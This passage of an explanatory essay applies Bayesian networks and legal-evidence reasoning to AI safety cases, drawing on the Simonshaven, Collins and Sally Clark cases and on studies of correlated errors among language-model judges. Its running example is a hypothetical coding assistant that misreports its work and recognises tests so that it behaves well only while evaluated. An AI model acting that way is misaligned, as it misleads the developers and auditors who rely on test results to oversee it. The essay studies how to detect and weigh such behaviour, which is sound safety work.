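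Where that is impossible, an analyst can keep the accounts in separate networks. *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (Neil, Fenton and colleagues, 2019) proposes that each side in a legal case build its own network, with its own variables and arrows. The judge or jury then gives more weight to whichever network better explains the facts, including those that come out during the trial. A developer and a critic could do this too, although somebody neutral would have to set the starting weights.

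Analysts can also reuse larger pieces of a network. Dawid and colleagues describe modules with inputs and outputs that can be used in many networks, or several times in the same one. *When stories and numbers meet in court* (Vlek, 2016) proposes standard structures for typical crimes, and Wiegerinck describes software for identifying victims from their relatives' DNA that generates a new network for each case. *AI for Evidential Reasoning* (van Leeuwen, Scheffers and Verheij) reports that Marouschka Vink of the Netherlands Forensic Institute presented template networks at a workshop in December 2025 as a way to build networks consistently across experts and cases.

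A template for AI test results might have the misreporting rate, evaluation awareness and the graders' accuracy as parents of every test suite. Auditors could then compare safety cases from different developers, and they would see if a developer had removed evaluation awareness. But any mistake in the template would appear in every safety case that used it.

### Six analyses of the Simonshaven case

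The Simonshaven case provides the best available comparison of Bayesian networks with other methods. A woman died violently on 11 August 2011 in a recreational area near the Dutch village of Simonshaven. Her husband said that a man had jumped out of the bushes and knocked him unconscious, and that he woke to find her dead. The trial court convicted him of manslaughter. Investigators then learned that another man had killed three women in the same area, and found a map at his home with crosses near the murder scenes. The appeal court still convicted the husband again.

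Researchers analysed the case in six ways for the journal *Topics in Cognitive Science*, working from translated court documents and not the full case file. Fenton and his colleagues built their network in roughly 25 hours of work between the four of them. As they added the evidence, the probability of guilt changed as follows:

| Evidence added | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The husband had a motive and was physically capable | 21% |
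| Associates said he owned that type of gun, and a witness saw a car at the pump station | 53% |
| Forensic evidence about the gun | 93% |
| A witness contradicted his account of the walk | 96% |
| The police handled the scene poorly and found no man in the bushes | 80% |
| Evidence pointed to the other killer | 46% |
| The other killer did not fit the husband's description | 74% |

The percentages make the evidence at the top of the table look weaker than it is. Going from 1% to 21% multiplies the odds by at least 13, so motive and physical capability counted for about as much as the forensic evidence about the gun, or more. That seems like too much weight, given that the evidence of capability was that people had seen him carry heavy car parts. But because the team published its figures, anyone can check this weighting and object to it.

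The final 74% falls short of the 95% that the team took as the standard for conviction. To test how much this result depended on their estimates, they varied the network's 99 independent probabilities one at a time. Only seven could raise the probability of guilt above 95%. One was the chance that the police would miss a man in the bushes after handling the scene poorly, which the team had put at 50%. If it were under 8%, the failure to find him would have been strong evidence that he was never there. The probability of guilt would also have been just over 95% if only ten people had been in the wood.

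Meester is not reassured, because we learn nothing about other networks by varying the numbers in a single one. He thinks two teams working independently would undoubtedly reach very different results. Christian Dahlman, who also analysed the case, had drawn an unpublished network that looked very different from this one. Meester's objection seems right, and it applies equally to a safety case whose author varies a network's numbers without also varying its arrows.

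Prakken, Bex and Mackor summarise the other analyses in *Editors' Review and Introduction*. Dahlman multiplied likelihood ratios, grouping items that depended on each other, and concluded that guilt was not proved beyond reasonable doubt. Floris Bex compared three stories, using more than fifty arguments, and found the story of the husband's guilt better than the two that supported acquittal. He also noted that the husband had never answered some of the critical questions against him. Peter van Koppen and Anne Ruth Mackor compared scenarios informally. They stressed that the husband had described an attacker in the bushes before anyone had evidence of such a man.

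Prakken laid out arguments and counterarguments much as a Wigmore chart does. He found the argument for guilt "defensible", meaning it holds under some reasonable ways of settling the conflicts between arguments but not all, so on his analysis a conviction was not justified. He could also list what would have to be settled to justify one, such as whether the police had searched properly for traces of another attacker. Verheij ranked the possible accounts without needing exact probabilities, and in his analysis guilt was proved. But he was reconstructing the appeal court's reasoning, so his result does not independently support conviction.

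Some of these disagreements have little to do with method. Dahlman considered the possibility that a fellow criminal had attacked the husband, who had a criminal background, while Prakken thought this too implausible to include. Dahlman had also helped to develop a way of setting prior odds from the number of people at the scene, but did not use it here. Prakken and colleagues think he might well have found guilt proved if he had. The verdict could therefore depend on which alternative explanations analysts included and what prior odds they chose.

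The comparison was not a controlled experiment, as its editors acknowledge, so it can't show whether judges or safety assessors would reason better with a network. At the December workshop, Helen Qiao presented results suggesting that people and language models both revise their beliefs less than Bayes' theorem requires. A network with sound numbers would correct that error. But critics in law have long worried that non-specialists find Bayesian reasoning so counterintuitive that using it would cause more mistakes than it prevented.

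### Networks in safety engineering

Engineers have also tried Bayesian networks. *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, by Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues, presents one built for the nuclear industry.

Bayesian networks have a discouraging record in safety cases, however. *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) discusses a replication study by Graydon and Holloway of twelve methods for calculating confidence in a safety case, some of which used Bayesian networks. Graydon and Holloway changed the example safety cases and checked whether the confidence changed sensibly. For every method whose original examples they could reproduce, they found changes that led to unrealistic results. Sometimes confidence in a conclusion stayed high even when a crucial premise was false.

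An assessor has to say how probable the conclusion is for every combination of true and false premises. The coding assistant's safety case has three main premises, about misreports, the company's other checks and changes to the model, so the table of probabilities needs eight rows. At least one premise is false in seven of them, and an assessor who doesn't know what to put in those seven might enter 50%. If she then learns that the company has no other checks, the network will still give a 50% chance that the assistant is safe to use.

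Nešić and colleagues avoid this by calculating only a lower limit, which counts the conclusion as supported only when all its premises are true:

P(conclusion) ≥ P(conclusion | all premises true) × P(all premises true)

Suppose the conclusion is certain if all three premises hold. If the premise about misreports has a probability of 92%, the other two have 90% each, and all three are independent, the lower limit on the conclusion's probability is about 75%. The assessor no longer has to invent numbers for the other seven rows, but she ignores the chance that the assistant is safe even though a premise is false, for instance because it misreports so rarely that the company's other checks don't matter. It is sensible for a safety case to underestimate safety, but the limit falls quickly as premises are added. Ten independent premises at 90% each would give only 35%, which might reflect how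 finely the author had divided the argument more than how safe the system is.

They tested their method on the same altered safety cases on which earlier methods had failed, and the confidence changed as they expected. This is a real improvement, but it does not show that systems with high confidence scores have fewer accidents.

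## When items of evidence depend on each other

The assessor of the coding assistant still has to add suite B, the 400 clean tests that another team ran. She could multiply the likelihood ratios for suite A and the transcripts. But if the model recognises tests, suites A and B would both come out clean for that reason, and multiplying their ratios would count part of the evidence twice.

Two items of evidence are dependent if learning one changes how probable the other is, even when we already know whether the claim is true. Two people who watched a robbery will tend to agree because they saw the same thing, so their agreement is persuasive. But if one person only heard the story from the other, they would agree even if the story were false, so the second account adds almost no evidence.

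### Collins, Clark and de Berk

In June 1964, somebody pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Witnesses described a blonde white woman with a ponytail, who left in a yellow car with a bearded black man at the wheel. At the trial of Malcolm and Janet Collins, the prosecutor had trouble proving who the robbers were, so he called a mathematics instructor and asked him to assume some frequencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them:

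| Characteristic | Assumed frequency |
|---|---|
| Bearded black man | 1 in 10 |
| Mustache | 1 in 4 |
| Blonde white woman | 1 in 3 |
| Ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Car with an interracial couple inside | 1 in 1,000 |
| Yellow convertible | 1 in 10 |

The product of these figures is 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor called his figures conservative and suggested that the true figure was closer to 1 in a billion. The jury convicted the couple.

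Malcolm Collins appealed, and the Supreme Court of California reversed the judgment in *People v. Collins* (1968). Nobody had offered evidence for any of the six frequencies or proof that the characteristics were independent. Men with beards often have mustaches too. If they all did, the mustache wouldn't narrow the description, and the product would be 1 in 3 million. A black man and a white woman in a car together are an interracial couple by definition, so the prosecutor had counted their races twice. The court calculated that even if 1 in 12 million were right, there was a chance of over 40% that at least one other couple fitted the description.

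The Supreme Court of California accepted the same product rule for DNA profiles in *People v. Soto* (1999) because population geneticists generally accept it. A prosecutor can multiply probabilities when a qualified person has examined whether the factors are independent, which nobody had done for beards and ponytails.

At Sally Clark's trial, Roy Meadow put the chance of one baby in a family like hers dying of sudden infant death syndrome at 1 in 8,543, and squared it to get a chance of 1 in 73 million that two would. The Royal Statistical Society's *Statement regarding statistical issues in the Sally Clark case* (2001) objected that he had no data to justify treating the deaths as independent, and that the resulting error was likely to be large and to count against Clark. Mackor and Prakken use an estimate of 1 in 850,000, which is about 86 times as high as Meadow's. Combined with his figure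 for one death, it implies that a family that has lost one baby this way has a risk of about 1 in 100 of losing another.

The 2003 judgment in Clark's second appeal quashed both convictions, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results suggesting that her younger son, Harry, might have died of an infection. According to a case note in LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*, from an association of London criminal solicitors, the court thought the statistics would probably have been a separate reason to allow the appeal.

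The judgment also deals with a dependence between the two murder charges. The medical evidence about her elder son, Christopher, left room for doubt, which the jury may have resolved by looking at Harry's death. The court held that because Harry might have died naturally, the conviction for Christopher's murder was unsafe too.

A Dutch court sentenced the nurse Lucia de Berk to life in prison in 2003 for murdering patients, but she was acquitted in 2010. A statistician had put the probability that her shifts would coincide with so many deaths and resuscitations by chance at 1 in 342 million. He had multiplied figures from three wards and assumed that her shifts were random relative to the incidents. But nurses work runs of shifts, and a failing patient may have several crises in one week. Once the staff suspected her, they also looked harder for suspicious incidents during her shifts, so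 the list of incidents depended partly on her presence. Evaluators could make the same mistake if they learn which model wrote an ambiguous report before deciding whether it counts as a misreport.

### Experiments on repeated evidence

Like jurors, other people can miss dependence between items of evidence. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) found that people were as confident in a conclusion when several articles relied on the same primary source as when the articles relied on different ones, even just after saying that independent sources deserved more belief.

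*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) describes an economics experiment in which participants estimated a number from several reports. Some reports partly repeated a signal that participants had already seen, and many people treated the repetition as new information. Most could do the arithmetic needed to correct for it, and they did much better when the experimenters drew their attention to the underlying signals. Neither study involved safety assessors, but this result gives some reason to think that showing shared causes on the chart would help.

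### Adding suite B

If the model doesn't recognise tests, suite B has a 67% chance of a clean result under the claim and a 1.8% chance under the rival. Including the 20% chance that the model does recognise tests raises these to 73.6% and 21.4%, so the likelihood ratio for suite B alone is about 3.4.

An assessor who treats recognition as a separate 20% chance for each suite can multiply the three ratios:

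3.2 × 3.4 × 3.9 ≈ 42

From even odds, this gives a probability of 98% for the claim. But a model with the habit of recognising tests and behaving well in them would pass both suites, so the two amount to a single suite of 1,000 tests:

[0.2 + 0.8 × 0.368] / [0.2 + 0.8 × 0.00004] ≈ 2.47

Multiplying 2.47 by the transcripts' ratio of 3.87 gives a combined ratio of about 9.6, which makes the probability of the claim 91%. Before suite B, the ratio was 12.3 and the probability was 92%, so suite B's 400 clean tests made the claim slightly less probable.

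Each suite on its own supports the claim, but a clean suite B counts against it once the assessor knows that suite A was clean. If the rival is true, an assistant without the habit would almost certainly have failed suite A, so the assistant that passed it almost certainly has the habit and has a 99% chance of passing suite B as well. If the claim is true, the assistant could easily have passed suite A without recognising it and might still fail suite B, so its chance of passing is only 77%. The likelihood ratio for a clean suite B, given a clean suite A, is therefore about 0.78.

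A perfect record over 1,000 tests is some evidence that the assistant recognises tests, because an assistant that misreports in 1 task in 1,000 and can't recognise tests has only a 37% chance of such a record. When the assessor adds suite B, the probability that the assistant has the habit of misreporting rises from 36% to 46%.

Most pairs of real suites probably fall between these extremes. If each suite still has a 20% chance of being recognised, but a model that recognises suite A has only a 50% chance of recognising suite B, the total ratio is about 18, which gives 95%. Suite B stops helping when that 50% chance rises above about 75%. Whether suite B's tests look different to the model matters more than whether a different team ran them. A developer could investigate this by changing the file names, prompts and tools that reveal one suite and checking whether the model still recognises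 the other.

### Unanimous witnesses

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyse the same effect in police identity parades. They take their error rates from experiments with staged crimes. Witnesses failed to pick out the culprit 48% of the time when he was present, and an innocent suspect would have had about a 13% chance of being picked. Gunn and colleagues then suppose that 1% of parades are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that 90% of witnesses at a biased parade pick the suspect whether he is guilty or not.

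From even odds, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to about 94%, and no number of unanimous witnesses can raise it to 95%. With thirteen, it falls to about 52%, because so many fallible people would be unlikely to all agree unless something was wrong with the identity parade. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule in the Talmud under which a defendant in a capital case went free if all the judges found him guilty.

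In this model, a biased parade provides no evidence, and neither does a recognised test in the coding assistant example. Gunn and colleagues discuss a similar example, in which the clay of a Roman-era pot is tested to find out whether the pot was made in Britain or Italy. They note that if even the faulty measurements carried a little information, confidence would fall and then rise again as results accumulated. Tests that a real assistant recognises might still reveal some difference between a good assistant and a bad one, but the developer could need a very large number of them to benefit.

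### Two-legged safety arguments

Engineers often try to avoid a shared weakness by supporting one claim with two different kinds of evidence. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) built a Bayesian network of such an argument for the claim that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One "leg" is a long run of tests without a failure, and the other is formal verification that the system meets its specification.

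Both legs depend on somebody having understood what the system should do, even though they look separate. A single misunderstanding could produce both a faulty specification and a faulty oracle for judging the tests. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, either leg alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and using both reduces this to 4.5%. An assessor who treated the doubts as independent and multiplied them would get 1.4%, about a third of the correct figure.

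The link between the specification and the oracle can matter more than the amount of doubt about either. In a simpler version of the network, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. The final doubt is 0.02% if the oracle is always right in those cases and 9.8% if it is always wrong.

In another example, adding a second leg lowers the assessor's confidence. She starts with 80% confidence in the claim. A successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure alone would raise it to 99.96%. Both together would raise it to only 96.7%.

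The cause is an assumption that any system will pass verification against a wrong specification. With these numbers, a system passes against a correct specification only about 1% of the time, because the network gives a very low probability that a system is perfect. A pass therefore raises the chance that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. When the specification is wrong, the oracle is nearly always wrong too, so the assessor loses much of the confidence she had gained from the tests.

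Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of these numbers may not match any real expert's beliefs. The example with doubts of 12% and 4.5% is probably a better guide to ordinary cases, and it favours using different kinds of evidence. But the other example is a good reason to calculate the effect of a second leg before adding it. Littlewood and Wright also say that someone who simply fed numbers into network software might never notice results like this.

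### Claims that must all be true

In these examples, several items of evidence support one claim. A safety case also contains claims that must all be true, and for these claims a shared cause often has the opposite effect.

Barrett and colleagues work through a fragment of the template for cyberattacks. Its claim is that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. They assign invented probabilities to the three sub-claims:

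- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day: 60%.
- The developer revises the safety case within five days of detection: 90%.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false: 80%.

Multiplying these three probabilities gives 43%. Barrett and colleagues also assign probabilities of 80%, 90%, 70% and 80% to four side-claims about matters such as where the evidence came from. The product of all seven probabilities is 17%, which they round to 0.2.

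Their other method is to add up the doubts. A claim at 60% has a doubt of 40%. The seven doubts total 150%, and subtracting this from 100% gives −50%, which they round up to zero.

Barrett and colleagues then calculate that, by either method, each of the seven components would need a probability of about 99.3% to reach 95% overall. They expect this to be extremely difficult for any claim in the fragment, and the fragment is only a small part of the safety case.

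However, they wrongly say that the sum of doubts assumes the claims are independent. The method follows from Boole's inequality, which states that the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate chances, however the events depend on each other. *Assurance 2.0*, from which the method comes, requires independence only for the product and describes the sum of doubts as sound but often very conservative. A reader who knows that the claims are dependent might therefore throw out both figures, even though the sum of doubts still gives a valid lower limit on confidence.

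There is also an upper limit, since several claims can't all be true more often than the least probable of them is. If *d* stands for the doubt about each claim:

1 − (sum of all *d*) ≤ P(all claims true) ≤ 1 − (largest *d*)

If seven claims each have a 95% probability of being true, the probability that all seven are true is between 65% and 95%. It is 65% if no two can be false at once, 95% if they are all false in exactly the same circumstances, and about 70% if they are independent.

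The three premises about the coding assistant have probabilities of 92%, 90% and 90%. If they are independent, the probability that all three are true is about 75%. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 72% to 90%, so the figure for independence is close to the bottom of the range. Barrett and colleagues point out that monitoring, revising the safety case and shutting the model down may all depend on the same budget and the same people. If a team that does one of these well tends to do the others well too, multiplying the probabilities gives a figure that is too low.

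When only one of several safeguards has to work, multiplying their failure rates is too optimistic if they tend to fail together. Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will both fail 1% of the time if they are independent, but 10% of the time if the same attacks defeat both. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this reasoning to "defence in depth", which means layering imperfect protections. It compares seven alignment techniques on seven ways they could fail, because layers that all fail in the same ways give no more protection than one. A safety case for a monitored model may need one calculation for its safeguards, only one of which has to work, and another for its premises, which must all hold.

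### Errors that language models share

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models. Several graders may not be equivalent to several independent witnesses, because different models can make the same mistakes. Since 2025, researchers have measured how often this happens.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. When models acted as judges, they also overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too.

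A formula from survey statistics converts such correlations into an effective number of judges. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, then:

effective number = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

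When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the shared errors may be defensible, since people disagreed a lot on a third of the sentence pairs. But Kohli also found an effective number of about two independent judges on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

Newer models still seem to have this problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of examples, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. In a separate group of smaller open models, judges with the same style of prompt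 had errors no more alike than judges with different styles.

The effective number of judges measures how much independent information a panel provides. Adding five smaller models to six leading ones doubled it, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A panel can gain independence by adding poor judges. Hossain and colleagues also found that the average correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable, if the errors are concentrated in one group of judges.

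Language models also make correlated errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This is a reason to doubt methods that use a panel of models in place of experts, and a stronger reason to doubt Barrett and colleagues' panel, which consists of fifty copies of one model.

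For the coding assistant, suppose three graders each miss half of misreports, and the developer counts a report as false if any of them flags it. If they miss misreports independently, all three will miss a misreport an eighth of the time. Setting recognition aside, suite A's ratio would then be about 115. If they all miss the same misreports, the ratio is 15, the same as for one grader.

### Finding evidence with different weaknesses

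A few causes are likely to affect several results in any AI safety case. The table lists the most obvious ones and, for each, some evidence it would not affect.

| Shared cause | Possible effect | Evidence it would not affect |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompting method | A capable model fails every test of a dangerous capability | Attempts by another team with its own tools and extra training |
| The same grader | One kind of misreport goes unnoticed in every suite | A program that compares each report with the logs |
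| The same training data | The model has already learned from tasks like those in every suite | New tasks that nobody has published |
| Evaluation awareness | Every suite comes out clean | Transcripts from real use |

The author should give each shared cause its own variable in the network, with arrows to every result it could affect. An auditor who disagrees about a cause can then change one number and see the effect on everything below it.

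Measuring a shared cause is better than guessing at it. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes judges share. The developer of the coding assistant could show the same planted misreports to all its graders and count how many all of them miss. Testing the graders separately would give each one's error rate but not this count.

If nobody can estimate the dependence, the author can give the result under both extremes. For the coding assistant, the author would report that suite B changed the probability of the claim from 92% to somewhere between 91% and 98%. Given that range, a decision-maker will probably not want to pay for a suite C of the same kind.

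Another 300 clean transcripts would be more useful. Along with suite A and the first 300, they would give a total ratio of about 47, or 98%, and we wouldn't have to assume that the two suites are independent. But if the same person reads all 600 transcripts, her competence is a shared cause. If she catches either every misreport or none, with a 50% chance of each, her first 300 transcripts have a ratio of only 1.7, and another 300 would lower it to 1.5. If a second reviewer, whose competence doesn't depend on hers, read the new transcripts, the ratio for all 600 would be about 2.8.

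## How much precision the numbers can bear

With both test suites, the 300 transcripts, a 20% chance of evaluation awareness and even prior odds, network software would calculate a 90.53% probability for the coding assistant's claim. Changing the 20% to 21% would lower the result to 90.22%. Nobody can distinguish a 20% chance of evaluation awareness from a 21% chance, so the decimals are meaningless, and even a figure of 90% needs justification.

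### Where the numbers come from

The inputs to that calculation have different origins. The reviewer's catch rate could be a measured frequency, if the developer tests her with planted misreports. The 20% is somebody's judgement. The even prior odds are a convention, like the 50% prior that the Netherlands Forensic Institute uses in immigration cases. The software multiplies them together, and its output doesn't show which inputs came from measurement, judgement or convention.

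Even a measured frequency takes some judgement to use. *In Defence of Subjectivity* (Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, 2026) gives the example of a district where local residents commit 80% of burglaries. A judge still has to decide whether that figure is relevant to a suspect caught at a train station. Similarly, a reviewer who finds half of the planted misreports may find less than half of the real ones if those are subtler.

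### Sensitivity analysis

An assessor can find out which inputs matter through sensitivity analysis, which means changing them one at a time. Fenton and his colleagues did this with their Simonshaven network. The table shows the results for the invented example, assuming that the claim and the rival are the only possibilities.

| Input | Value in the example | Changed to | Probability of the claim |
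|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 91% |
| Chance of evaluation awareness | 20% | 5% | 97% |
| | | 50% | 84% |
| Prior odds | 1 to 1 | 1 to 10 | 49% |
| | | 10 to 1 | 99% |
| Share of misreports the reviewer catches | Half | A quarter | 83% |
| | | Three-quarters | 95% |
| Share of misreports the graders catch | All | Half | 93% |
| Rival rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 300 | 75% |
| Link between awareness and misreporting | None | Awareness 10% likely under the claim, 30% under the rival | 85% |

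Changing the prior odds affects the answer most, partly because the table varies them tenfold. A fair comparison would vary each input only as far as informed people might disagree about it, but they could easily disagree tenfold about the prior odds for a new model. Records of how often earlier versions misreported would narrow that disagreement. The developer could also collect so much evidence that the prior hardly matters. Starting from prior odds of 1 to 10, no number of extra clean tests would bring the claim to 95%, but about 960 clean transcripts instead of 300 would, provided the reviewer has an even chance of noticing each misreport.

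The chance of evaluation awareness and the reviewer's catch rate each move the answer by 12 or 13 percentage points. The developer should probably measure the catch rate first, because that could be done by planting misreports among the transcripts, which might take a few days, whereas measuring awareness would take a careful experiment on many tasks.

In the graders' row, worse graders make the claim more probable, which looks wrong. This happens because a perfect record over 1,000 tests is a little suspicious, and less suspicious if the graders miss things. An author who finds a result this odd should trace its cause before trusting the rest of the table.

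Changing one input at a time can also miss the worst case. An auditor who starts at odds of 1 to 10 and puts the chance of evaluation awareness at 50% will get a probability of only 35%.

### Whether a likelihood ratio should carry an interval

Forensic scientists disagree about whether an expert who reports a likelihood ratio should attach a range to it. Franco Taroni, a forensic statistician at Lausanne, is a prominent opponent. He argues, with Bozza and other colleagues, that a probability expresses a person's state of knowledge and is not a property of the world. We can give a range for the length of a table because the table has a true length. On this view, a probability has no true value for a range to contain, and an expert who is unsure about an input should account for that doubt in the single number she reports.

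The arithmetic supports Taroni's position when one person has to make one decision. Suppose the 20% stands for the share of similar models that recognise tests and behave well in them, and the assessor thinks 5%, 20% and 50% are equally likely to be the right share. To decide today, she needs only the average, 25%, which makes the probability of the claim 89%.

But Iyer and Lund (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, argue that Bayesian decision theory covers only personal decisions, and does not excuse an expert witness from describing the uncertainty in a ratio she gives to someone else. They propose a "lattice of assumptions", which sets out the assumptions an analyst could make, and an "uncertainty pyramid", which shows how the range of possible ratios widens as she relaxes them. Their examples involve the refractive index of glass and automated fingerprint scores.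 In an earlier version, Lund and Iyer (2016) point out that conclusions can vary even among assumptions that all fit the available data.

The evidence about the coding assistant shows how wide such a pyramid can get:

| Assumptions allowed | Likelihood ratio for all the evidence |
|---|---|
| The model never recognises tests | 33,000 |
| Up to a 5% chance that it does | 31 to 33,000 |
| Up to a 50% chance that it does | 5.3 to 33,000 |
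| The reviewer may also catch either every misreport or none | 2.3 to 33,000 |

Other forensic scientists replied in *A response to 'Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence'* (2018) that nobody wants courts to accept an expert's ratio without question, and that courts usually examine its basis quite thoroughly. They still recommended giving the court a likelihood ratio, with information about how the expert constructed it.

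Both sides therefore want the expert to disclose her assumptions. For safety cases, Iyer and Lund have the better argument. The defence of the single number relies on lawyers questioning the expert, but a safety case has no built-in opponent to do that. So an auditor needs to see how much other reasonable assumptions would change the result.

Higher-order probabilities offer a compromise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who lacks exact figures can use a set of probabilities, an interval, or a probability distribution over the possible values. In the example with three equally likely shares, the clean results make the higher shares more probable, so the assessor could report a 23% chance that the share is 5%, a 31% chance that it is 20% and a 46% chance that it is 50%. The corresponding probabilities of the claim are 97%, 91% and 84%, and their weighted average is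 still 89%. The weights are guesses too, but reporting all three probabilities shows readers that a good study of test recognition could move the answer in either direction, and roughly how far, which helps in deciding whether to fund one.

### What Graydon and Holloway tested

A method for scoring safety cases can be based on sound probability theory and still not work. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016, a NASA report; shorter journal version 2017) examined twelve such methods. Five used Bayesian networks, and one used weighted averages. The other six used Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar, which separates disbelief in a claim from a lack of evidence about it.

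When they altered the published examples, they kept the original weights and rules where they could, so that nobody could blame the results on unreasonable settings. Nine of the twelve methods gave implausible answers. Two others had no example they could reproduce, and the last had an example that was unsuitable for altering.

In one test, a safety argument covered 21 hazards, and the evidence that one of them had been eliminated was almost worthless. The score for the whole argument fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the good evidence about the other hazards outweighed it. Graydon and Holloway then relabelled nineteen of the other hazards as a single hazard. The score dropped to 0.08, although the system and the evidence had not changed.

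Another method used the analyst's confidence that the list of hazards was complete as an input. Lowering that input from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%. A third method rated a hazard log with a questionnaire, which covered points such as whether a different person had checked the log and whether there was information on the staff's competence. A log produced and checked by two engineers with a long record of incompetence could get top marks, because the rating depended on whether that information existed and not on whether it was favourable.

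There was little evidence that the methods worked. One team compared its formulas with the judgements of 31 master's students, but used the same judgements to tune the formulas. Another team surveyed 21 safety experts. Thirteen agreed that its method would make assessments more accurate and none disagreed, but nobody had checked whether they were right.

Graydon and Holloway think that whoever proposes a method for scoring confidence in an argument must show that it works, but they do not blame probability theory or rule out that some method could succeed. They suggest checking whether different people get similar scores for the same argument, whether the scores stay stable when people write the argument differently, and whether low scores go with more accidents. They point out that agreement alone is not enough, because a method that always reports medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable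 without measuring anything.

### A panel of language models

The same point applies to the panel of fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini that Barrett and colleagues used in place of human experts. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make forecasts, see a summary of one another's answers and revise their own. They assigned each copy one of forty roles, such as a macroeconomist or a regulatory policy analyst, and had it estimate a probability. They stopped if the standard deviation of the answers was under 10 percentage points. Otherwise they showed the copies the results and had them answer again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted toward copies whose answers had changed less between rounds.

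To validate the panel, Barrett and colleagues gave it 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. They report that the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. Good calibration means that events a forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The humans had one unfair advantage, since they could use news from months after the model's training data ended.

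Barrett and colleagues ran the panel ten times on each of eight doubts about the cyberattack template, and the standard deviation between runs was only 4 to 7 points. They present this consistency as a benefit, and it does make the process easier to audit, because an outsider can run it again. But the copies share the same weaknesses, so their estimates can be close together and all wrong. The weighting may make this worse, because a copy that repeats the same mistake in every round counts for more than one whose answers change.

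We can also learn little from the validation about safety cases. The questions were about general events, and each had a definite answer by the time of the test, whereas a doubt such as "evaluators may bias tasks under pressure" may never have one. Calibration by itself is a weak test. If 40% of the questions turned out "yes", a forecaster who said 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The panel did give less extreme probabilities than the humans.

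A fairer test would use past safety judgements whose outcomes are now known, such as whether a later team elicited a capability that earlier testers had missed. Until someone runs such a test, the panel is more useful for suggesting doubts to investigate than for assigning probabilities to them.

### Soundness before numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby think an assessor should calculate confidence only after checking that every step of the argument follows and that the evidence is good enough, and then finding and resolving defeaters. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) answers Graydon and Holloway on this basis. An argument with worthless evidence about one hazard would fail the first check, so the assessor would not calculate a score that hid the problem.

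This answers the most embarrassing examples well, but it relies heavily on a yes-or-no judgement about whether each claim is true. It also does not show that the remaining numbers are accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby have shown that their method avoids particular mistakes, which is weaker evidence than the experiments and historical studies Graydon and Holloway asked for.

They also no longer recommend multiplying probabilities or adding up doubts as general methods, because both give very low confidence and mostly ignore how the argument works. Instead, the assessor chooses a formula according to how the sub-claims support the main claim. The choice matters a great deal. In their example, three sub-claims have confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%:

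| How the sub-claims support the main claim | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| All must be true, and nothing is known about their dependence | At least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the problem | 85% |
| Each supports the whole claim in its own way, with independent doubts | 99.7% |

An author who wants a high score could get one by choosing the last row, so an auditor should ask why the author chose the formula before looking at the result.

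According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby had earlier warned that the absolute figures mean little. Good inputs are hard to get, and small doubts add up in a large argument, which is why Barrett's team needed 99.3% confidence in each component. Bloomfield and Rushby preferred to use the figures to compare arguments or to find where more work would help.

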